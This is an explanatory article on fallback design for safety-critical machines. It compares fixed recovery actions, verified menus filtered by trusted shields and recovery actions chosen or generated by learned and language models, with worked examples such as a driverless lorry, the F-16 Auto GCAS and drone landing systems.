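# Should a learned model ever choose the recovery action in a safety-critical fallback?

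## What a fallback is and where a learned model can enter it

A fallback is what an automated system does once its normal operation turns out to be unsafe or unavailable. For example, a driverless car pulls over, a drone hovers or lands, and a software agent that has damaged a database restores an earlier copy. The specific manoeuvre, command sequence or repair is called the *recovery action*.

Engineers have long built fallbacks, but fallbacks must now also handle failures of neural networks, which do much of the perception and steering in robots and vehicles and can fail on inputs unlike their training data. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats such networks as untrustworthy by definition and designs the rest of the system around that assumption. If a fallback exists because nobody can fully trust one learned model, it is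 not obvious that another should choose the recovery action.

There are four main answers. Engineers can fix the recovery action before the system runs. They can prepare a short list of actions, show that each is safe, and let a learned model pick one. They can let a planner or a learned model compose a new action at run time and check it before it is carried out. Or, where the system has no safe way to stop, they can rely on a learned recovery because no simpler method would work.

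### The fallback loop

Suppose a driverless lorry is travelling on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when its main camera stops producing usable images. Its fallback is a loop of four steps. The first is normal operation, in which the driving software steers by camera, radar and map. The second is the *trigger*, the monitor and rule that determine when the fallback starts. The rule might be to start after half a second without a usable image, in which time the lorry travels 12.5 metres. The third is the recovery action, such as braking. In the fourth, the system either hands control back to the normal driving software or brings the lorry to a final stop.

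*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and triggers when that path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain. It ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

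Designers must also decide when a fallback hands control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from *latched* ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time or a human operator's approval. An unlatched system can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers and wear out the machinery. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard on how automated light-duty vehicles bring themselves to a stop, prohibits a driving system from returning to normal operation automatically once it has begun its stopping manoeuvre.

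### The parts of Simplex

A widely used design for this loop is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. Its *advanced controller* is the capable but unverified component that runs the system in normal operation. The *baseline controller* takes over when the trigger fires; it is usually much simpler, and gives up performance for predictability. The *decision module* is the trusted component that decides which controller's commands reach the machine. The two controllers are also often called "primary" and "backup", or "high-performance" and "safe". In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back when the system is safe and stable.

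The decision module must act before the danger is immediate. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that machines have inertia, so by then it may be too late to correct course. Suppose the lorry's baseline controller brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. From 25 m/s, it needs ten seconds and 125 metres to stop. If the lorry is 100 metres behind a stationary queue at that speed, this controller can no longer prevent a collision.

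Designers therefore work with a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which a known policy can keep the system indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set using the baseline controller, which must keep the system in the set whenever it starts there. The decision module has to switch to that controller while the machine is still inside the set, with some margin. Stronger brakes would enlarge the lorry's recovery set, and a wet road would shrink it. The machine can be moving in these states, as in Hobbs and colleagues' examples of aeroplanes flying safe circles and spacecraft on safe orbits.

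Nesti and colleagues built the architecture around neural networks and tested it on a small wheeled rover and an inverted pendulum. They divided a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one, under an ordinary operating system. The other handles sensing and actuation and runs the monitor and the baseline controller, so the controls keep working if the network crashes or responds too late.

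The isolation guards against *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or condition defeats two components that were each meant to protect against the other's failure. Isolating the software is only part of that defence. If the lorry's baseline controller also needs the failed camera to find the lane, that one fault disables both controllers, however well the designers separated their code.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same scheme to machines that use large general-purpose networks such as language models. They describe it as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the physical system only while the monitored safety conditions hold. If those conditions fail, the safe controller could, for example, brake in an emergency, hover safely or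 drive at restricted speed.

### Four places for learning

A safety-critical system can use a learned model for perception, for triggering the fallback, for choosing among recovery actions, or for generating a new one. These uses are easy to confuse.

Perception is the least visible place where a learned model can enter a fallback. Even a lorry whose only recovery action is to brake in its lane has to locate the lane, and the software that does this from the sensors that still work may well be a neural network. A fallback with a fixed recovery action can therefore still depend on a learned model.

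A learned trigger is also possible. Nesti and colleagues list techniques for estimating how uncertain the network is, detecting inputs unlike its training data, and spotting inputs that an attacker has manipulated. They left all of these for future work and instead gave their rover a safety envelope, a rule that can limit a machine's speed and how close it comes to obstacles. They also mention training a network to estimate the recovery set, and advise certifying such a network before relying on it.

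Learning *when* to act carries different risks from learning *what* to do. A bad trigger can miss a real danger or fire when there is none. Both errors are serious. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. But whenever the trigger fires, even wrongly, the action that follows can still be one the engineers know in advance. If a learned model chooses the action, the lorry can do the wrong thing even when the trigger fires at exactly the right moment.

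Testing a trigger also differs from testing a choice of action. Engineers can replay recorded drives and count how often a trigger would have fired when it should. This doesn't work for a choice of action, because the action changes what happens next. A recording of a lorry that pulled onto the shoulder cannot show what would have happened if it had braked in its lane.

ISO draws the line in the same place. Its standard covers the stopping manoeuvre from start to end but not how a vehicle detects a failure and decides to begin, because the industry has no agreed classification of the cases. The dispute over learned recovery is about choosing and generating the recovery action. A system can use a learned model to trigger a fixed recovery action, or to choose the action after a hand-written trigger.

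### What a fallback aims for

For road vehicles, ISO calls the goal of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that gets it there. ISO adds that the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and that the vehicle may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in its lane.

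ISO's standard is for light-duty vehicles, so it doesn't cover the lorry. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) does cover driverless goods vehicles, including those on fixed routes between hubs, and its definitions are close to ISO's. After the stop, a person on board or at a remote post may ask the driving system to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash. Nobody has to show that it carries the lowest risk of all the options open to the vehicle, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopped driverless cars blocked traffic or emergency crews. Some regulators have begun to use a more modest term. A May 2026 proposal for the draft UN regulation on automated driving was to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with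 "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". UN regulators adopted the regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules and also lists the proposal. The EU kept the older wording in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which rewrote several definitions in March 2026 but did not change those of "minimal risk manoeuvre" and "minimal risk condition".

Different terms apply to software agents, which are programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. *Rollback* returns software or data to a recorded earlier state. A *compensating action*, such as refunding a payment, offsets the effect of an earlier action that cannot be erased. *Shutdown* stops the agent. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer accounts and emails their owners to say so. Rollback can restore the accounts, but the emails cannot be unsent,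 so the best available repair for them is a second message with a correction. Shutting the agent down prevents further deletions but repairs nothing, and may leave a job half done.

A system can also combine these actions. In the one Nesti and colleagues built, the layer of software beneath the two virtual machines can shut down one that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. The monitoring runs outside the virtual machine, so malicious software inside cannot tamper with it.

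### One lorry, three designs

With a fixed recovery action, the lorry brakes in its lane with its hazard lights on and comes to a stop ten seconds later. It does this on an empty road and in dense traffic, even if there is a wide shoulder beside it. The engineers know beforehand what it will do and have only one manoeuvre to verify.

The second design gives the lorry a *verified menu*, a finite list of recovery actions, each of which engineers have shown in advance to be safe under stated conditions. The lorry can stop in the lane, stop on the shoulder, or leave at the next exit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for UN guidance, lists much the same possible end states and adds the nearest parking spot. The conditions for the shoulder stop may include working side sensors and a clear shoulder. Reaching an exit two kilometres away takes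 more than two minutes of driving without the main camera, even at a steady 15 m/s. The system removes any action whose conditions are not met, and a *chooser* selects from the rest.

A learned model or a plain rule can choose the recovery action. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for choosing among several manoeuvres, which is to wait and engage the last one still available just before it is too late. ISO also expects the driving system to select a type of stop based on traffic and the state of the vehicle.

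In the third design, the lorry carries out a *generated recovery*, which a planner or learned model composes when it is needed. The lorry might slow down, pass a broken-down car on the shoulder, and pull into the emergency bay beyond. No engineer has examined that path in advance, so its safety depends on a *runtime check*, which tests, while the system is running, whether the proposed action keeps it safe. In Mehmood and colleagues' system, the decision module tests each proposed command sequence and stores the last one that passed. If the next proposal fails, or the test takes too long, the machine follows the stored sequence.

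The line between choosing from a menu and generating an action is not sharp, because a planner must still find the exact spot for a menu item such as "stop on the shoulder". With a menu, someone establishes that the action is safe before the lorry sets out, whereas with generation this happens while it is moving. The lorry cannot illustrate the fourth answer, learned recovery without a safe stop, because a lorry can always brake. An inverted pendulum can serve as the example instead, since it cannot pause and its pole must stay balanced while the controller recovers.

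Part of this disagreement predates current AI models. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues described two schools of thought in *runtime assurance*, the field that keeps machines safe by monitoring them and intervening as they run. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other assumes nothing about the backup controller's safety and checks its proposed trajectories during operation. They note that either approach can provide formal guarantees, but a guarantee derived from a model of the machine fails when the real machine differs too much from the model. For the lorry, that model has to include how well the lorry brakes when fully loaded on a wet road.

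## The case for fixing the recovery action in advance

The case for a fixed recovery action begins with Lui Sha, the University of Illinois computer scientist behind the Simplex architecture. He argued that engineers can safely use a component they cannot verify, as long as a simple component they can verify protects the system's most important properties.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a program that must sort a list correctly and, if possible, quickly. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, which is slow, always gives the right order, but they cannot prove the same of a faster program. They run the faster program inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The wrapper then reads through the result once to check the order. If the check fails or the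 faster program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the faster program does, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person did the fast sorting by hand.

Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command would keep the machine inside the simple controller's recovery set. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

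Sha also made an economic argument in a 2001 article, which Foo summarises in the slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Complex programs have more bugs, removing them takes effort, and every budget is finite. Sha modelled the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing as R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. If kCt/E is 0.1, a single program runs without failing with probability 90.5%. If the same effort is divided among three teams who each write a complete version, that probability falls to 74.1% for each version, and a majority vote among the three is right only 83.3% of the time. If the engineers instead spend half the effort on the complex program and half on a backup one-fifth as complex, at least one of the two runs without failing with probability 99.3%.

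These figures depend on the programs failing independently and on a perfect test deciding when to use the backup. Sha conceded that neither is easy to achieve. Voting also beats the single program once that program fails less than about 4% of the time. The formula is therefore more useful as a reason to put effort into one simple backup than as a way to predict a real system's reliability.

### Classical Simplex for a linear system

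Sha's check needs a precise boundary for the recovery set. Engineers can compute one when the machine is roughly linear, meaning that its state x (a list of numbers such as position and speed) changes at the rate ẋ = Ax + Bu. Here u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe the machine. The baseline controller uses *state feedback*, u = −Kx, so its command grows in proportion to the machine's distance from the target state. The machine's state then changes at the rate ẋ = (A − BK)x.

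The machine also has limits, such as a top speed or the end of a track. Each limit is a flat boundary in the space of possible states, and together they enclose a many-sided region. The decision module's recovery set must fit inside this region.

To find one, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that keeps shrinking while the baseline controller is in charge. For a linear system they can use V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix (one that makes V positive everywhere except at the target). The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, which has to meet two conditions:

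- V shrinks under the baseline controller, which is true if (A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) is negative definite.
- The ellipsoid respects every limit. For a limit written as aᵀx ≤ 1, this means aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1.

If the engineers solve for Q = P⁻¹ instead of P, both conditions become *linear matrix inequalities*, a type of constraint that standard software handles well. The software finds the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them. The engineers can also include limits on the motors or brakes, because the baseline command is a linear function of the state.

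Hobbs and colleagues work through a small example, which one can picture as a trolley on a track. Its position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, and the baseline controller sets the acceleration to −x₁ − x₂. They use the function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Under this controller V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target, x₁ = x₂ = 0, so a trolley that starts inside the ellipse V ≤ 1 stays inside it. A trolley at rest at position 0.8 has V = 0.77 and is inside the ellipse. At the same position but moving outwards at speed 0.6, it has V = 1.26. It is still within both limits but outside the region where the proof holds. The decision module therefore predicts the state one step ahead and switches to the baseline controller if V is about to exceed 1.

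### The lorry's brakes

Applying the same reasoning to the lorry takes only simple arithmetic. If it now has stronger brakes, which decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared, and braking starts 0.2 seconds after the trigger, a lorry moving at 25 m/s travels 25 × 0.2 = 5 metres before it begins to brake. It then needs v²/2a = 625/10 = 62.5 metres to stop, for a total of 67.5 metres.

The lorry must therefore start its recovery when the clear distance ahead falls to 0.2v + v²/10, plus a margin for errors in measuring distance and for the distance travelled between checks. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the lorry travels 2.5 metres between checks at 25 m/s. At 15 m/s, the trigger distance is 25.5 metres plus the margin.

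An engineer or inspector can check this rule on paper, without any training data, only because the lorry's action is known in advance. If the lorry might instead swerve onto the shoulder, that manoeuvre would need a separate calculation, with its own assumptions about grip and free space.

### What a simple second channel is worth

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) quantify the value of simplicity. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, where a *demand* is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary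 system is hard-wired and much simpler.

It is tempting to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, but this is usually wrong, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by considering whether the simple channel is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail critically however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The derivation has three steps:

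1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or not, and this is the same on every demand. For given values of p_A and p_B, a failure of A on one demand is therefore no evidence about whether B is perfect, and the two probabilities multiply.

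The result is that P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Being 99% sure that the simple channel is perfect makes the bound a hundred times lower than A's own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible only down to about 10⁻⁴, so testing alone could hardly support a bound of 10⁻⁵. They also add an allowance for faults common to both channels, and their suggested value of 10⁻⁵ would double the total.

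Now suppose the second channel is a large neural network. It almost certainly mishandles some input, so p_B is close to 1 and the bound is close to 10⁻³, which is what channel A achieves alone. The network might catch most of A's failures, but the engineers could claim credit for that only by measuring how often the two fail together, which is much harder than examining a simple device. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but fails extremely rarely. That standard would also be hard for a large network to meet.

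The bound is also hard to meet with a fixed action, because p_B covers the whole second channel, including its sensors. The lorry's braking rule is simple, but the second channel is still complex if it relies on a neural network to detect the queue ahead. A plain radar measurement of distance would be a better candidate. Either channel can brake the lorry when there is no danger, so adding a second one can increase false alarms.

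Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *GURU* that a model's own confidence cannot serve as an independent check, because it "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". In the system they built at the company MSBAI, learned models may propose and rank actions, but fixed rules and validated physics calculations determine which ones go ahead. Their objection is therefore to letting a learned model decide what is safe, and it would not rule out letting one choose among actions already shown to be safe.

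### The record in aircraft and cars

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, has the best practical record of any fixed recovery action described here. Its single manoeuvre is a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these.

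Having only one manoeuvre made testing more productive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 hours of test flights before the system entered service, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, all using the same manoeuvre. If those recoveries had been split evenly among the nine manoeuvres of the related system for avoiding mid-air collisions, each manoeuvre would have been tested fewer than 180 times.

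The designers also took care not to interfere with pilots. Hobbs and colleagues rank the priorities as first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this the engineers concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots liked the manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.

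A count of saves leaves out failures and false alarms, so it does not give a success rate. Avoiding the ground also suits a fixed action unusually well. The ground does not move, and the system locates it with GPS and a stored terrain map, according to AFRL. Pulling up is nearly always the right response, and the designers could list the exceptions. The system stays inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Motorway driving has far more exceptions, and most of them involve moving objects.

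In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to plan a car's path by imitating 300 hours of expert driving, then added a rule-based layer that checked whether each plan was physically feasible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided predicted collisions. If a plan failed, the layer generated simple alternatives that held a speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It discarded any that failed the same checks and used the remaining one closest to the network's plan.

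The table gives their simulation results in events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Network alone | With rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Passive behaviour here means the car fell behind the recorded human drive and was more than 5 m/s slower. With the layer in place, even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions, as we would expect from Sha's argument. In more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers aboard, the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time.

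SafetyNet is better evidence for simple rules than for a single fixed action, because its fallback layer chose among several manoeuvres and used the network's plan as a guide. The layer did not guarantee safety, however. In one simulated failure, the network's plans had each passed the checks but had brought the car close to the dividing line. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the layer had too little room to keep a comfortable distance.

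### Learning around a fixed action

Supporters of fixed actions can still use learning elsewhere in the system, such as in the trigger. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. Its only recovery action was to switch off the rotors and open a parachute. They trained the trigger by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The penalty for leaving the box was one point, and the designers could adjust the penalty for opening the parachute. Raising the parachute penalty made the trigger less likely to end the flight.

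The trigger added up nine weighted quantities, such as the drone's distance from the edges, its speed and the wind. The team chose this over a neural network, which would be hard to verify. At first, random experimentation during training opened the parachute on every flight. The team solved this by starting with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a set distance from the edge.

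The learned trigger consistently beat the distance rule in random winds that pushed an unprotected drone out of the box about a quarter of the time. It could distinguish a drone heading for the edge from one flying alongside it. However, the simulated parachute slowed only the drone's vertical motion, so the experiment is weak evidence about where a drone would drift under a real parachute.

Learning can also reduce how often the system needs its fallback. In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a failure until someone switched it back on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain this controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is in charge. The network continues to propose commands, but they run only in a simulator. Training heavily penalizes commands that would have taken the system out of the recovery set.

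Control returns to the network only when the machine is well clear of danger. At full speed, the simulated rover switches to the baseline controller when the next command would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It switches back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, and the gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching. A poor return rule would waste time but would not make the rover unsafe, because the original trigger would still apply.

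Phan and colleagues tested the rover's network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after about 71,000 retraining updates. The runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and those in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. In a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes, they started with a deliberately undertrained network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The rover's training and test used the same obstacles, so its improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings. But the safety argument does not depend on the network improving, because the baseline controller and the trigger stay the same throughout.

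### Where fixed actions fall short

Fixed actions are often more cautious than necessary. The trolley moving outwards from position 0.8 at speed 0.6 is outside the ellipse, but the baseline controller would stop it at about 0.94 and bring it back without breaking a limit. The ellipse excludes this state only because it is a simple shape that has to fit inside a square. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, find the same problem in more complex systems, where verification errors build up and the proven region becomes too small. The decision module then takes control from the advanced controller unnecessarily.

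One remedy, described by Hobbs and colleagues, is to simulate the baseline controller from the current state and see whether it reaches the ellipse safely. The trolley would pass this check. Maderbacher and colleagues instead enlarge the proven region while the system runs. When the advanced controller tries to leave the region, the baseline controller takes over, and the software tries to prove that the baseline would also have been safe from the state the advanced controller was about to enter. If the proof succeeds, the system allows that state next time. If it fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the proven region. This search recovers more performance, but it means the recovery action is no longer entirely fixed in advance.

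A model that overestimates what the machine can do is more dangerous than an overcautious one. If the lorry's brakes slow it by only 4 m/s² on a damp road, a trigger set at 67.5 metres with no margin will fire as designed, but the lorry will still hit the queue at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). Engineers can assume the worst road and the heaviest load, but then the lorry will brake earlier than necessary on good roads. Maderbacher and colleagues observe that many papers on Simplex assume a verified baseline controller, although the safety guarantee depends on that verification. In fields such as chemical processing, where precise models are rare, Foo notes that engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

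The calculation also protects only against the danger its designers had in mind. It accounts for what is in front of the lorry but not for a coach following closely behind. Engineers could add rules for the coach, tunnels and railway crossings, but each rule would make the simple channel more complex, and so make it harder to claim that the channel is probably perfect.

Finally, some systems have no good action to fix in advance. The baseline controller in the artificial pancreas can only turn off the pump. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so it works only if the trigger fires before the dose becomes dangerous. If a machine cannot safely stop and nobody has a simple controller that keeps it stable, there is no known recovery set from which to calculate a trigger.

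## The case for letting a learned model choose from a verified menu

With a verified menu, the lorry could stop on an empty shoulder and still keep the advance proof that makes a fixed action attractive.

### Why safety need not depend on the chooser

Let x be the state of the machine, and number the recovery actions on the menu from 1 to n. For each action i, engineers establish a *certified region* R_i, the set of states from which that action is safe from start to finish. When the trigger fires, a trusted filter works out which actions are available:

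M(x) = {i : x ∈ R_i}

The chooser then picks one action from M(x). The machine is inside the certified region of every action in M(x), and the engineers have proved that any action started inside its certified region is safe. The chosen action is therefore safe whether the chooser is a neural network, a written rule or a roll of a die.

The chooser does affect cost. Let C(x, i) be the cost of taking action i in state x, including delay and blocked traffic. A good chooser picks the available action with the lowest cost. Suppose the lorry is travelling at 25 m/s with its stronger brakes, so a lane stop needs 67.5 metres of clear road. Engineers have certified the shoulder stop for use when there are at least 150 metres of clear shoulder and the side sensors are working. With 120 metres of clear road and 200 metres of clear shoulder, both actions are available. Choosing at random would leave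 the lorry in a live lane half the time. If a side sensor fails, the filter removes the shoulder stop and only the lane stop remains.

If the chooser can switch actions partway through, the argument also requires each action to keep the machine inside that action's certified region until the action finishes. The current action then always stays on the menu, and the chooser can switch only to another action that is safe from the new state. The lorry could still alternate between heading for the shoulder and heading for the next exit for several kilometres, so designers would also want to limit the number of switches.

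*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller with this separation. A neural network predicts the progress and risk of up to 16 candidate actions and ranks them. A shield with no learned parts then rejects any candidate that fails one of eight tests, including ones for collisions, joint limits and stopping distance. The network can reorder the actions that pass but cannot admit one that fails. The candidates are ordinary task actions, but the same logic applies to recovery actions.

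Zhong and colleagues keep the shield rather than rely on a very large penalty for collisions, because a badly mistaken network could still rank an unsafe action first, however large the penalty. Their design also lets the robot act without waiting for the full ranking, which takes 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, compared with 14 for the shield. If the ranking arrives late, the robot acts without it and the shield still applies.

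### Where the argument fails

The filter has only an estimate of the state. If the lorry's radar reads 70 metres of clear road but can be wrong by 5 metres, the true distance may be 65 metres, which is too short for a lane stop. A conservative filter therefore keeps an action only if every state consistent with the sensor readings lies inside that action's certified region. This keeps the safety proof valid, but it leaves fewer actions on the menu when the sensors are poor, and poor sensing is often what triggers the fallback.

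Like the lorry's braking rule, a certified region covers only the hazards its designers considered. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone and a burning roof. If the region for a roof landing is defined only by size, slope and obstacles, a flat roof that is on fire still qualifies. Zhong and colleagues list other hazards, including a transparent obstacle that a depth sensor misses and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

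In these cases the chooser does affect safety, because one that recognises fire will avoid the roof and a random choice may not. Zhong and colleagues' simulations of a robot arm provide slight evidence of this. With the same shield, the robot collided in 7% of 600 episodes when it chose at random and in 3% when it used the learned ranking. Both figures would have been zero if the shield had covered every way of colliding. This is awkward for supporters of learned choosers, because their best safety argument concerns hazards that the proof leaves out.

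The filtered menu can also be empty. Zhong and colleagues handle this with a ladder of four responses, which the robot tries in order:

1. Brake to a stop, using a manoeuvre that engineers have certified for every state in the robot's operating range.
2. Reverse along the recorded path to the last state in which some action passed the shield.
3. Ask the planner for more candidates, over a shorter time ahead and with more variety.
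4. Call a human operator.

The robot stops before replanning so that it is not still moving while a learned planner searches for an action that might pass. One of the shield's eight tests rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to make the certified stop afterwards, so the stop is, in effect, always on the menu. A stop that always works would end the ladder at the first step, so the other three steps make most sense as ways to start moving again. A machine that cannot stop safely would not have that first step. The robot used the ladder in 8% of episodes with the learned ranking and 11% without it.

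### Language models as choosers

Several groups have turned to language models because these can recognise hazards that nobody listed. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built an early version called AESOP. Their simulated drone delivers a package and has two recovery actions, landing in a parking lot and landing in an open field. AESOP works in three steps:

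1. A small language model converts a description of what the drone sees into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the embedding is unlike those from earlier, uneventful flights, the trigger fires.
2. A larger language model receives the description and the list of available landings. It replies that the drone should carry on, or names one of the landings.
3. While the drone waits for the reply, a planner keeps every landing reachable. It computes a path to each one and requires all the paths to begin with the same commands. Flying that shared stretch rules out none of them.

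Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen landing area within a fixed time and without breaking its limits, provided the model's reply arrives by a deadline. They allowed 1.5 seconds for the reply and planned four seconds ahead. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area the model chose. It did so in 23% of cases with an earlier planner that ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that began planning only after detecting danger.

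These figures show that the drone could carry out the chosen fallback, but not that the choice was right. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 judged whether an unusual sight called for a fallback. When it reasoned step by step, it was right 90% of the time and missed 11% of the dangerous cases. Sinha and colleagues did not score how well the model chose between fallbacks, and they say this needs more analysis.

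The models of 2024 were also slow. In timing tests for the real drone, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to respond, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. At 25 m/s, the lorry travels 77.5 metres in 3.1 seconds, which is more than its stopping distance. If it held that speed for the 3.1-second wait, it would need 145 metres of clear road to keep the lane stop available. The drone slowed down to deal with the same problem.

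Ganai and colleagues' system, FORTRESS, does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. Engineers write general strategies, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. During normal operation, a *vision-language model* (a network that takes images as well as text) marks places in the camera image that fit a strategy. A language model lists possible dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and FORTRESS sets a threshold for each by comparing its embedding with those of situations known to be safe. When the trigger fires, FORTRESS tries the strategies in turn until it finds a path that avoids the dangerous places.

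The table gives the average times on the drone.

| Task | When it runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the trigger | 5.8 |
| List possible dangers | Before the trigger | 3.7 to 15.7, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before the trigger | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Check a place for danger | After the trigger | 0.011 |
| Plan a path | After the trigger | 1.28 |

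In a city simulator, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two other planners that were given the same landing places. One, based on AESOP, avoided only physical collisions, so it sent the drone close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. The other kept four metres away from every object it detected and often found no path.

The danger check was less consistent. Ganai and colleagues tested it on descriptions collected by a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The check caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions with the best embedding model, but only 59% with the model that had done best on a set of boating scenarios. Designers would therefore have trouble knowing in advance which model would work best in a new setting. Asking a reasoning model directly was nearly as accurate on the robot's data, with a balanced accuracy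 (the average of the scores on safe and unsafe cases) of 0.87 against 0.90, but it took about three seconds per question.

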